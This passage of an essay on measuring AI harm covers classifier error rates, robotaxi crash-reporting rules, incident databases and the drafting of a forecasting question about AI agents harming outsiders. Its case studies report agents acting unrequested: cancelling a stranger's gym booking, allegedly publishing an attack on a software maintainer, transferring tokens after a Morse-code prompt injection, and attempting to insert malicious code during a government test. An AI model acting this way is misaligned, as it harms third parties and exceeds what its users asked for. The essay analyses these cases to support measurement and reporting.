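In the example, this gives (0.01079 − 0.01) / 0.79, or 0.1%, which is correct. But when the harm is rare, a small error in the specificity greatly changes the result. If the author wrongly believes that the specificity is 99.1%, the answer is 0.23%, more than twice the true rate. If the author believes it is 98.9%, the answer is below zero, which is impossible. Estimating the specificity to within a tenth of a percentage point would require checking about 38,000 harmless conversations.

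Checking only the conversations the classifier flags takes much less work. If people review a random 1,000 of the 10,790 flagged conversations, they should find about 74 real cases. Multiplying that proportion by the measured share and dividing by the sensitivity gives an estimate of 0.1%, with a margin of about 0.02 percentage points either way. This method doesn't require the specificity, but the sensitivity is still hard to measure because the 200 missed cases are scattered among almost 990,000 unflagged conversations, or about one in 5,000.

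Both methods fail if the error rates were measured on material unlike the conversations being counted. A classifier tested on English conversations about suicide may miss far more cases in Polish, or in conversations about eating disorders. Users' slang also changes, so a sensitivity measured last year may be wrong this year. Both methods also need correct answers to compare with, which may not exist if human judges often disagree about what counts as harm.

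### A change in crash reporting

Robotaxis seem like an easy case, because US law requires companies to report crashes and firms publish the number of miles they drive. Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required reports of certain crashes involving automated vehicles. Mengesha and colleagues use these reports together with their own estimates of mileage:

| | 2024 | 2025 |
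|---|---|---|
| Crashes with injury or property damage | 537 | 1,021 |
| Miles driven | 57 million | 187 million |
| Crashes per million miles | 9.4 | 5.4 |

The rate fell by 42%, but NHTSA changed its reporting rule on 16 June 2025. Under the third amendment to its order, a company doesn't have to report a crash that causes only minor property damage unless it expects the damage to exceed $1,000. The previous version had no such minimum. Mengesha and colleagues cite the April 2023 version and don't adjust for the change, although their question covers any property damage.

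The new rule could easily explain a good part of the fall, but probably not all of it. At the 2024 rate, 187 million miles would have produced about 1,760 crashes, or 740 more than companies reported. If 60% of the year's miles came after the change, about 1,060 of those crashes would have happened under the new rule, and the rule would have had to remove 70% of them to account for the whole fall. This seems like a lot, so robotaxis probably did become safer per mile. Mengesha and colleagues assume that each crash count is almost certainly within 10% of the truth, which is too confident for 2025.

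The amendment is a useful natural experiment, because some crashes were reportable both before and after it. An analyst can compare crashes in which an air bag deployed or somebody went to hospital with crashes that caused only property damage. These are invented rates per million miles:

| Type of crash | Before the change | After the change | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air bag or hospital | 2.0 | 1.6 | 20% |
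| Property damage only | 7.0 | 3.5 | 50% |
| All reported crashes | 9.0 | 5.1 | 43% |

The new minimum doesn't affect the first row, so the 20% fall there is an estimate of the real improvement. If minor crashes had also fallen by 20%, their rate would have dropped to 5.6. The new minimum would then account for the remaining drop, from 5.6 to 3.5. Under a constant definition, crashes would have fallen by 20% instead of 43%.

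This reasoning assumes that serious and minor crashes would otherwise have changed in step. That might be wrong if, for example, a software update mainly prevented scrapes in car parks, or if companies started driving on motorways in the same month. Serious crashes are also rarer, so their rate varies more by chance. Comparing the few months on either side of the change, city by city, would reduce the first problem but increase the chance variation.

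An analyst could instead apply the $1,000 minimum to the older reports. This method is better if the reports describe the damage well enough, because it doesn't depend on how the severity of crashes changed. But estimating the cost of a dented door from a two-line description introduces other errors.

### What the AIID's new guide does to comparisons

The AIID's rule change is harder to handle than NHTSA's because it doesn't divide incidents by date. Atherton and McGregor apply version 2 of their guide, from October 2026, to new entries and to old ones that editors are revising. They want any wider cleanup of older entries to be a planned project with a record of the changes. Editors may therefore have applied the old rules to a 2024 incident they added that year and the new rules to one they added in November 2026. Splitting a graph by incident date at 1 October 2026 won't separate entries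 made under the old rules from those made under the new ones.

The guide's rules on campaigns and aggregate studies could raise or lower the total count. Counts for particular technologies may change more. The guide introduces clearer labels for AI agents and coding assistants, but editors who correct an old entry for another reason don't have to research its missing labels. A graph of "AI agent incidents" could rise steeply because older entries lack the label.

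Running the old and new versions on the same cases works for a changed definition as well as for a replaced classifier. When the United States adopted a new system for coding causes of death in 1999, the National Center for Health Statistics recoded deaths from 1996 to compare the two systems. The new system attributed about 30% fewer of those deaths to influenza and pneumonia than the old one had. Without that comparison, someone could have mistaken the drop for an improvement in medicine.

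The AIID could do this with a few hundred reports. Suppose editors apply both guides to the same 300 reports from several years and find 200 incidents under the old guide and 180 under the new one. Multiplying old totals by 0.9 would make them roughly comparable with new ones. Each kind of harm needs its own factor, because the new rules might exclude no car crashes but a third of the entries about chatbots.

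Reclassifying every report is even better where practical. MIT plans to do this for its incident tracker by running an updated model with new instructions on the full set of AIID reports. Using a single classifier for all years removes the break between old and new labels, but it can't add reports that nobody submitted. It will also change the published figures for past years, so MIT should keep the old version available.

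### Why subtle harms go missing

A harm has to pass through six stages before it appears in a public database. Mengesha and colleagues describe them as a funnel:

1. The harm is detectable.
2. Someone recognises that an AI system was involved.
3. A record of it survives.
4. The record reaches someone who reports it.
5. The database picks up the report.
6. The report fits the database's definition.

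Losses compound across the stages. If a fatal robotaxi crash has a 95% chance of passing each of the six stages, 74% of such crashes will reach the database. If a case of someone growing dependent on a companion chatbot has a 50% chance at each stage, fewer than 2% of such cases will. A database with ten of each could then represent about 14 actual crashes and 640 actual cases of dependence.

Whoever writes the definition controls only the last stage. In this example, adding emotional dependence to the definition would at most double the number of recorded cases, because most cases never reach that stage. But a clear category could have an indirect effect if it encouraged doctors or teachers to record what they see.

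Subtle harms can go unrecorded at nearly every stage of incident reporting. Mengesha and colleagues give the example of a credit-scoring model that penalises people from certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English. Each applicant sees only their own rejection, and nobody can compare it with the others. No applicant can afford a lawsuit, no journalist writes about it, and the lender eventually replaces the model. Applicants were harmed, but no report reached an editor for review.

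These biases would matter less for trends if they stayed the same, because a database that always includes 2% of cases will show a doubling when harm doubles. But the percentage can change quickly when a topic becomes news. If a widely reported lawsuit doubles both the chance that families recognise a chatbot's role and the chance that a journalist covers their story, the number of entries will quadruple with no change in harm. This could partly explain the AIID's increase from two entries to 12 in the self-harm study, since the lawsuits attracted so much attention.

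Mengesha and colleagues recommend studying harm this common and private through surveys and through data from the companies that run the systems. A survey can find people who would never contact a journalist, as long as the questions describe experiences they can recognise. "Did you ever hide from your family how much you used the chatbot?" will work better than "Did an AI system harm you?"

### Why attacks lack a usable denominator

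The natural measure of exposure to attacks is the number of attempts. Nobody knows that number, because attackers don't disclose their plans and targets often ignore or miss failed attempts.

Mengesha and colleagues tried to find out how often AI-enabled attacks on large financial firms lead to data breaches. In figures from the telecommunications company Verizon, confirmed breaches at these firms fell from 117 to 50 in a year, while breaches across the whole financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300. Breaches made up 87% of the recorded incidents at large firms in the first year and 96% in the second. These shares are probably so high because firms deal with failed attacks themselves and call in outside investigators only after losing data, not because almost every attack succeeds. The sources also didn't separate attacks that used AI from the rest, so the team sensibly declined to classify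 the trend.

Investment scams that use deepfakes show how uncertain the numerator can be as well. In 2025, the FBI received about 73,000 complaints of investment fraud. The number of AI-enabled cases among them depends on the definition:

| What counts | Cases in 2025 |
|---|---|
| The complaint mentions AI | About 4,400 |
| The complaint describes cryptocurrency investment fraud, which the FBI associates with AI-generated media | About 62,000 |
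| The same type of fraud, including victims who never complained | About 1.24 million |

The last figure assumes that only one victim in 20 complains, an estimate based on surveys from 2005 to 2017. The largest figure is about 280 times the smallest. The first figure probably misses many victims who didn't realise a video was fake, and the second figure includes scams in which the criminals used no AI.

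Researchers can replace the missing denominator with the number of people who could be targeted, such as the 249 million American adults who use the internet. This rate is easy to calculate, but it measures how likely an adult is to become a victim rather than how likely an attempt is to succeed. Suppose criminals make a million attempts in one year and 1% succeed, then make ten million the next year and 0.5% succeed. The number of victims rises from 10,000 to 50,000, or from 4 to 20 per 100,000 of these adults. An adult is five times as likely to become a victim, although each attempt is half as likely to succeed. Someone deciding how many fraud investigators to hire needs the rate per adult, while someone testing whether warnings help people recognise deepfakes needs the success rate per attempt.

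A survey could estimate both by asking a random sample of people whether they received a suspicious investment offer in the past year and whether they lost money. If 800 of 10,000 people had received one and 24 of those 800 had lost money, the success rate per person approached would be 3%. Respondents can't reliably tell whether a voice or face was artificial, so the survey should ask about all such offers, and investigators who can examine the recordings should estimate what share used AI.

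## A worked example: drafting and testing one definition

Suppose a forecaster asks, "Will an AI agent harm someone in 2027?" Two judges apply this wording to the gym waitlist case, treating it as if it had happened in 2027, and disagree. Judge A answers yes, because the agent displaced a stranger from first place on the list. Judge B answers no, because losing a place in a queue is too small a loss to be harm, and because the agent moved the user up as he wanted.

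Both judges can find support in the press. *AI agent hacks gym booking system* (Sharma, 2026) reports that the user never asked the agent to remove anyone. *AI Genie in the Wild* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the ABC's version, in which the user asked whether moving to the top was possible.

FutureSearch's *Write Resolution Criteria That Hold Up* gives a similar example, "Will Waymo expand to London?" "Expand" could refer to a press release, a testing permit or a paying passenger, which could be months apart. Metaculus compares a question's criteria to a legal contract. If two careful readers interpret the criteria differently, at least one will get an unfair score.

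### The event and the agent

The forecaster first needs to define what counts as one event. It could be everything an agent does on a single assigned task, including repeated runs. In one of Anthropic's test incidents, Claude reached the same real company in four runs, which a judge might otherwise count as four events. The new wording excludes harm that can't be tied to a datable event, such as a slow rise in dependence on chatbots.

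"Agent" also needs a definition, because ordinary words often turn out to be ambiguous. *Types of specification problems in forecasting* gives the example of a 2016 bet about restaurants selling cultured meat. Near the end of 2021, it was unclear what "regularly sell" and "restaurant" meant, and an arbiter had to settle the bet. The forecaster could define an AI agent as software in which a machine-learning model chooses actions and carries them out through digital tools, without a person approving each one.

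This excludes robotaxis, which would otherwise make the answer "yes" within days, since companies reported about a thousand crashes in 2025. *Best practices for question writing*, a guide from Parallel Forecast, lists such "trivial pathways" among the ways a question can fail. The definition also excludes chatbots that only talk, and therefore most of the known psychological harm. Metaculus suggests replacing an overly vague question with several specific ones, so a forecaster who also cares about chatbots should write a second question instead of broadening the definition of "agent".

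### The action and its cause

The two judges disagreed about whether the user had requested the cancellation. The forecaster can settle this by stating that a request for a result doesn't cover every way of achieving it. An action counts as requested only if the instructions describe it or a competent human assistant with the same instructions would have understood that it was wanted. Cancelling a stranger's place fails both tests whether the agent did it before or after the user asked to move up, so the judges no longer need to know the order.

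The condition fits ASD's description of the case, in which the agent achieved the requested task in a way that the user hadn't explicitly approved. ASD calls this *specification gaming*, where an agent finds a shortcut that technically meets an objective but conflicts with the user's intent. The condition excludes harm that the user wanted, such as a scammer's agent emptying bank accounts, so someone counting AI-enabled crime would need a different question.

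For causation, the forecaster can use the but-for test and tell the judge to imagine that the agent hadn't sent the unrequested cancellation but that everything else, including the flaw in the gym's software, was the same. The stranger would still have kept first place, so blaming the software doesn't change the answer. The test excludes harm that would soon have happened anyway, as when an agent deletes files from a disk that fails an hour later.

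### The outsider and the harm

The question is about people who didn't choose to use the agent, so "someone" becomes an *outsider*, meaning a particular person or organisation other than the agent's user, operator or developer. The outsider's name need not be public, because settling a bet doesn't justify publishing the names of private people. The change excludes harm an agent does to its own user, even if it deletes all of the user's data.

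Judge B also objected that the loss was too small. A list of qualifying harms that includes losing a booking or a place in a queue resolves this. A minimum dollar value wouldn't help much, because nobody knows what a place on a waitlist is worth. The list's disadvantage is that one lost place counts as much as one family's stolen savings, but the panel can publish the kind of harm in each case so that readers can set the trivial ones aside. The list leaves out distress on its own, which would need a test like the one in harassment law.

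### Attackers, tests and people with bets

If an attacker tricks someone else's agent, the attacker has requested the action, so a judge who reads the definition literally might reject the case. The forecaster can prevent this by stating that an instruction from someone with no right to give it isn't a request. Harm that stays among people who agreed to a test or game doesn't count.

Betting on the question could also give someone a reason to cause an incident. A trader who had bet on "yes" could run an agent on a badly protected booking site and hope that it misbehaved. Metaculus asks question writers to imagine stakes high enough that someone would interfere with events to change the answer. If that interference would be harmful or illegal, they should normally avoid the question, though Metaculus allows exceptions for questions of wide public interest. The forecaster can exclude events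 arranged to affect the question, but the panel won't always detect them, so keeping the stakes low would also be wise.

### Evidence, judges and dates

The whole account must be more likely than not to be true. The forecaster also requires some evidence of the agent's action besides the agent's own statements and people repeating them, because a fake chat screenshot takes minutes to make and traders have a motive to make one. Users can have other interests in a story. The gym agent's user works for a company that sells AI products, according to Information Age's *AI agent hacks gym to book workout*, which is a reason to want a second source.

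The definition should not require a company to admit that its agent caused the harm. Metaculus' *Question Approval Checklist* advises against questions that depend on somebody saying particular words, such as one asking when a losing candidate will "concede". People under pressure choose vague words, and a company might write only that its agent "may have been involved".

*Systematizing epistemics principles for resolving forecasts* describes two ways to write rules. An author can specify the details at the start, or state general principles and set up a procedure for deciding the details later. The forecaster can do both by writing detailed conditions for the known disputes and leaving the rest to a panel guided by a stated purpose. The purpose must be in the criteria, because Metaculus treats a question's background section only as information for forecasters.

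Dates need the same care. In 2025, the forecasting company Good Judgment published an article called "What's a month?" about a televised disagreement over Tesla shares. Full calendar dates and a time zone prevent most such arguments.

### The headline

Under these conditions, "Will an AI agent harm someone in 2027?" would almost certainly resolve "yes", because several events in 2026 would have qualified. It would be better to count the qualifying events of 2026 and ask whether the 2027 count will exceed a number close to that total. Checking the past also helps forecasters avoid asking about something that has already happened. Metaculus once asked whether Facebook would introduce a feature explaining its news feed recommendations, and had to resolve the question as ambiguous because the feature already existed.

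The headline has to change along with the conditions. A commenter on *Ambiguity in prediction market resolution is harmful* cites a market on the betting site Kalshi, in which many traders lost real money, as an example of how hard it is to write unambiguous criteria that also match the headline. A headline that says "harm someone" would mislead people here, because the question now covers only harm to outsiders from unrequested actions.

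### The finished question

This text is an invented example, and the number ten is a placeholder. It gives separate conditions for "yes", "no" and annulment, as beza1e1, who had created nearly 200 markets, does in *How to write forecasting questions*. Writing out the "no" condition makes the author check that the question has one, even though it can seem redundant.

> Will a panel confirm that AI agents caused at least ten unrequested harms to outsiders in 2027?
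>
> The purpose is to measure how often AI agents harm people and organisations that have no part in building or using them. An event qualifies if it meets all eight conditions.
>
> 1. Event: One event is everything that one or more agents do on a single assigned task, including repeated runs of it. The harm first occurs between 1 January and 31 December 2027, UTC.
> 2. Agent: An AI agent is software in which a machine-learning model chooses actions and carries them out through digital tools, without a person approving each one. Vehicles, robots and weapons do not count.
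> 3. Action: The agent does something that its user or operator has not requested. A request for a result covers only those means that the instructions describe, or that a competent human assistant with the same instructions would have understood to be wanted. An instruction from someone with no right to give it is not a request.
> 4. Cause: Without that action, the outsider would probably not have suffered the same kind of harm within a year. The chain of causes ends where somebody independently decides to use a different AI system.
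> 5. Outsider: The harm falls on a particular person or organisation other than the agent's user, operator or developer. The public need not know who it is.
> 6. Harm: The outsider suffers a physical injury; loses money, property, data, an account, a booking or a place in a queue; has private data exposed or computers taken over; or is the subject of a published accusation that a reasonable person in the same position would expect to damage their reputation. Distress alone and falling market prices do not count.
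> 7. Consent: The harm reaches someone who has not agreed to take part in a test, game or demonstration, or a system whose owner has not entered it in one. Nobody arranged the event to affect how this question resolves.
> 8. Evidence: Evidence published by 31 March 2028 makes it more likely than not that the event meets conditions 1 to 7 together. Some evidence of the agent's action comes from a source other than the agent's own statements and people repeating them.
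>
> Anyone may nominate up to three events by 31 March 2028. The panel named in the annex rules by majority by 30 June 2028, under the annex's rules on replacements, conflicts of interest and appeals. For each event it publishes the verdict, the deciding condition, the kind of harm and any attacker.
>
> The question resolves "yes" if the panel confirms ten or more events, and "no" if it confirms fewer. The organisers annul the question only if they cannot form a panel, or if the wording has two reasonable readings that give different final answers and the stated purpose does not settle which one applies. Doubt about the facts counts against an event and is not a reason to annul.

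If people nominate 60 events, and each needs just over two 13-minute verdicts on average, the panel will spend about 28 hours on the question. Metaculus' staff have a limit of about 15 minutes, so they would be very unlikely to take it on.

### Eight cases

The table treats each case as if it had happened in 2027.

| Case | Verdict | Deciding condition | Still disputable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gym waitlist | No | Evidence: the cancellation rests on the agent's own message | No |
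| PocketOS deletion | Yes | Outsider: the company's customers lost bookings and records | No |
| Attack on the software maintainer | Probably yes | Action: the operator denies ordering the post | Yes |
| Trading bot | Probably no | Outsider: the owner of the tokens is unclear | Yes |
| Claude evaluation cases | Yes | Consent: the companies had not agreed to the tests | No |
| Fabricated citation in a court filing | No | Agent: a tool wrote the text and a lawyer filed it | No |
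| OpenAI's weekly-user figures | No | Event: the figures describe a population | No |
| Chatbot outage | No | Action: no agent did anything | No |

Judges A and B can now agree on the gym case, but their answer is probably wrong. Requiring a second source makes fake evidence less useful, but it also excludes this story, which is more likely true than false. The answer would change to "yes" if records from the booking company appeared before the deadline.

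The attack on the maintainer remains disputable because it is unclear whether the agent acted without direction. Scott Shambaugh puts the chance that it did at 75%, which would be enough, but a judge who distrusts the anonymous operator could put it below 50%. Rewording the definition won't help, although a full record of the operator's instructions would.

The trading bot case is harder. According to the OECD, the attacker sent a prompt in Morse code that tricked the agents into transferring three billion tokens. The attacker had no right to give that instruction, so the action was unrequested. But if the tokens belonged to the company behind the bot, the loss fell on the operator and the event doesn't qualify. If they belonged to xAI, which made the chatbot but not the bot, a judge could reasonably call xAI either an outsider or one of the developers. The forecaster could add that when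 agents act together, all their developers are insiders. This would settle xAI's status but also exclude cases in which one company's agent cheats another's.

The citation would need a closer look if an agent had researched, written and filed the motion by itself. The opposing side might then have lost money paying lawyers to answer arguments based on cases that don't exist.

Doubtful cases matter only when the total is close to the threshold. Four of them can't change the answer if the panel is sure of 15 events, but they decide it if the panel is sure of only eight. The definition still needs a pilot with new cases and new judges.

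### A rule for a database

A database of harm by AI agents could adapt the definition like this:

> Editors must add an entry when a source alleges a specific event in which an AI agent's unrequested action harmed a particular outsider, or could readily have done so had something outside the system not intervened. At least one source must support the event, the agent's role and the harm or near harm. Editors must write "allegedly" or "reportedly" for anything that a court, a regulator or the company concerned has not confirmed, and must attach later reports of the same event to the existing entry. They may correct, merge or withdraw entries, but must record why.

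The rule follows the inclusion test that Atherton and McGregor give AIID editors. It is narrower than the AIID's scope because it covers only agents, so it excludes the fabricated citation. The instruction about later reports prevents double counting.

Under this rule, the gym case gets an entry with the word "reportedly". So does the trading bot, because an editor can record an alleged loss by token holders without working out who owned the wallet. The agent that tried to get malicious code into a software project during a UK government test also gets an entry, as near harm.

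### A company's reporting policy

A company that builds or runs agents needs a rule that its staff can follow before the facts are clear:

> Staff must tell the safety team within 24 hours if they have reason to suspect that one of the company's agents took an unrequested action that harmed an outsider, or could readily have done so. The company becomes aware when any employee or contractor first has that reason, whether it comes from a log, a complaint or a news story. Within 72 hours of the company becoming aware, the safety team must notify any affected outsider it can identify, even if the cause is still unknown, and decide whether the law requires a report to the authorities. It must correct or complete the notice within 30 days. Attempts that a built-in safeguard stopped go into a separate log. The team must review a random sample of agent activity every month.

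The reporting period starts when the company becomes aware of the event, because a company can't report what it doesn't know about. The ABC's story about the gym appeared 102 days after the cancellation, long after a 72-hour period counted from the event would have expired. Under this rule, the 72 hours would have started no later than the day somebody at the company read the story.

Companies can delay a clock like this by not looking for incidents, so the policy requires a monthly review similar to the one that uncovered Anthropic's evaluation incidents. Shorter legal deadlines would still apply. The policy's standard of suspicion is lower than the "reasonable belief" in New York's law, so the safety team should usually hear of a case before the legal clock starts.

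The three versions share the same agent, action and outsider, but differ in these clauses:

| Clause | Forecasting question | Database rule | Company policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near harm | Excluded | Included | Included |
| Standard of proof | More likely than not, with a second source | A sourced allegation | Reason to suspect |
| Adjudicator | Panel of three | Editor | Safety team |
| Time limit | Fixed dates | None | 72 hours from awareness |
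| Doubt about the facts | The event does not count | The entry says "allegedly" | Report now, correct later |
| Gym waitlist | No | Yes | Yes, once the company hears of it |

The numbers in the three columns shouldn't be added together, because they can include the same events. A company could honestly report 40 events in a year while the database lists 12 of them and the panel confirms three.

### A checklist

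- Put the purpose in the criteria.
- Define every word that decides a known case.
- Say what the judge should imagine removed in the causal test.
- List the harms that count and the ones that don't.
- Say whether attacks, tests and near harm count.
- Name the sources, the standard of proof and the adjudicator, with replacements.
- Give calendar dates for the event, the evidence and the ruling.
- Write out what leads to "yes", to "no" and to annulment.
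- Compare the headline with the finished criteria.
- Try the definition on last year's cases, then give it to people who didn't write it.

### Signs of a failing definition

Frequent annulment usually means the author didn't foresee common situations. Bosse and colleagues put Metaculus' historical annulment rate at about 8%, and estimated about 4% for their own machine-written questions. Those questions were mostly about clearer matters than AI harm, so a somewhat higher rate would be reasonable here. If a quarter of the cases in a pilot have to be annulled, the author should find the condition responsible and rewrite it.

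A definition that no event ever meets often has too many conditions, even though each one is sensible. If a genuine case has a 90% chance of meeting each of eight independent conditions, it has only a 43% chance of meeting them all. Metaculus notes that a heavy burden of proof makes a question more likely to resolve "no", and accepts this as long as it is clear how the question could resolve either way. The author can test the definition on past events that it ought to include. If most of them fail the same condition, that condition is probably too strict.

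Verdicts may also depend more on the judge than on the case. For example, one judge might find 30 incidents in 40 files while another finds 12 in the same files. If they disagree mainly on one condition, such as whether a reasonable person would expect an accusation to damage someone's reputation, a few example rulings may help them agree. If they disagree on every condition, the author should probably rewrite the definition from scratch.

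Finally, a small change in wording may change the count a lot. For example, replacing "a particular person or organisation" with "a named person or organisation" in the finished question would exclude every victim whose name never became public. An author can test for this by making several small edits and applying each version to the same files. If one edit cuts the total from 20 to six, anyone who publishes the total should give both numbers and say which wording produced each.
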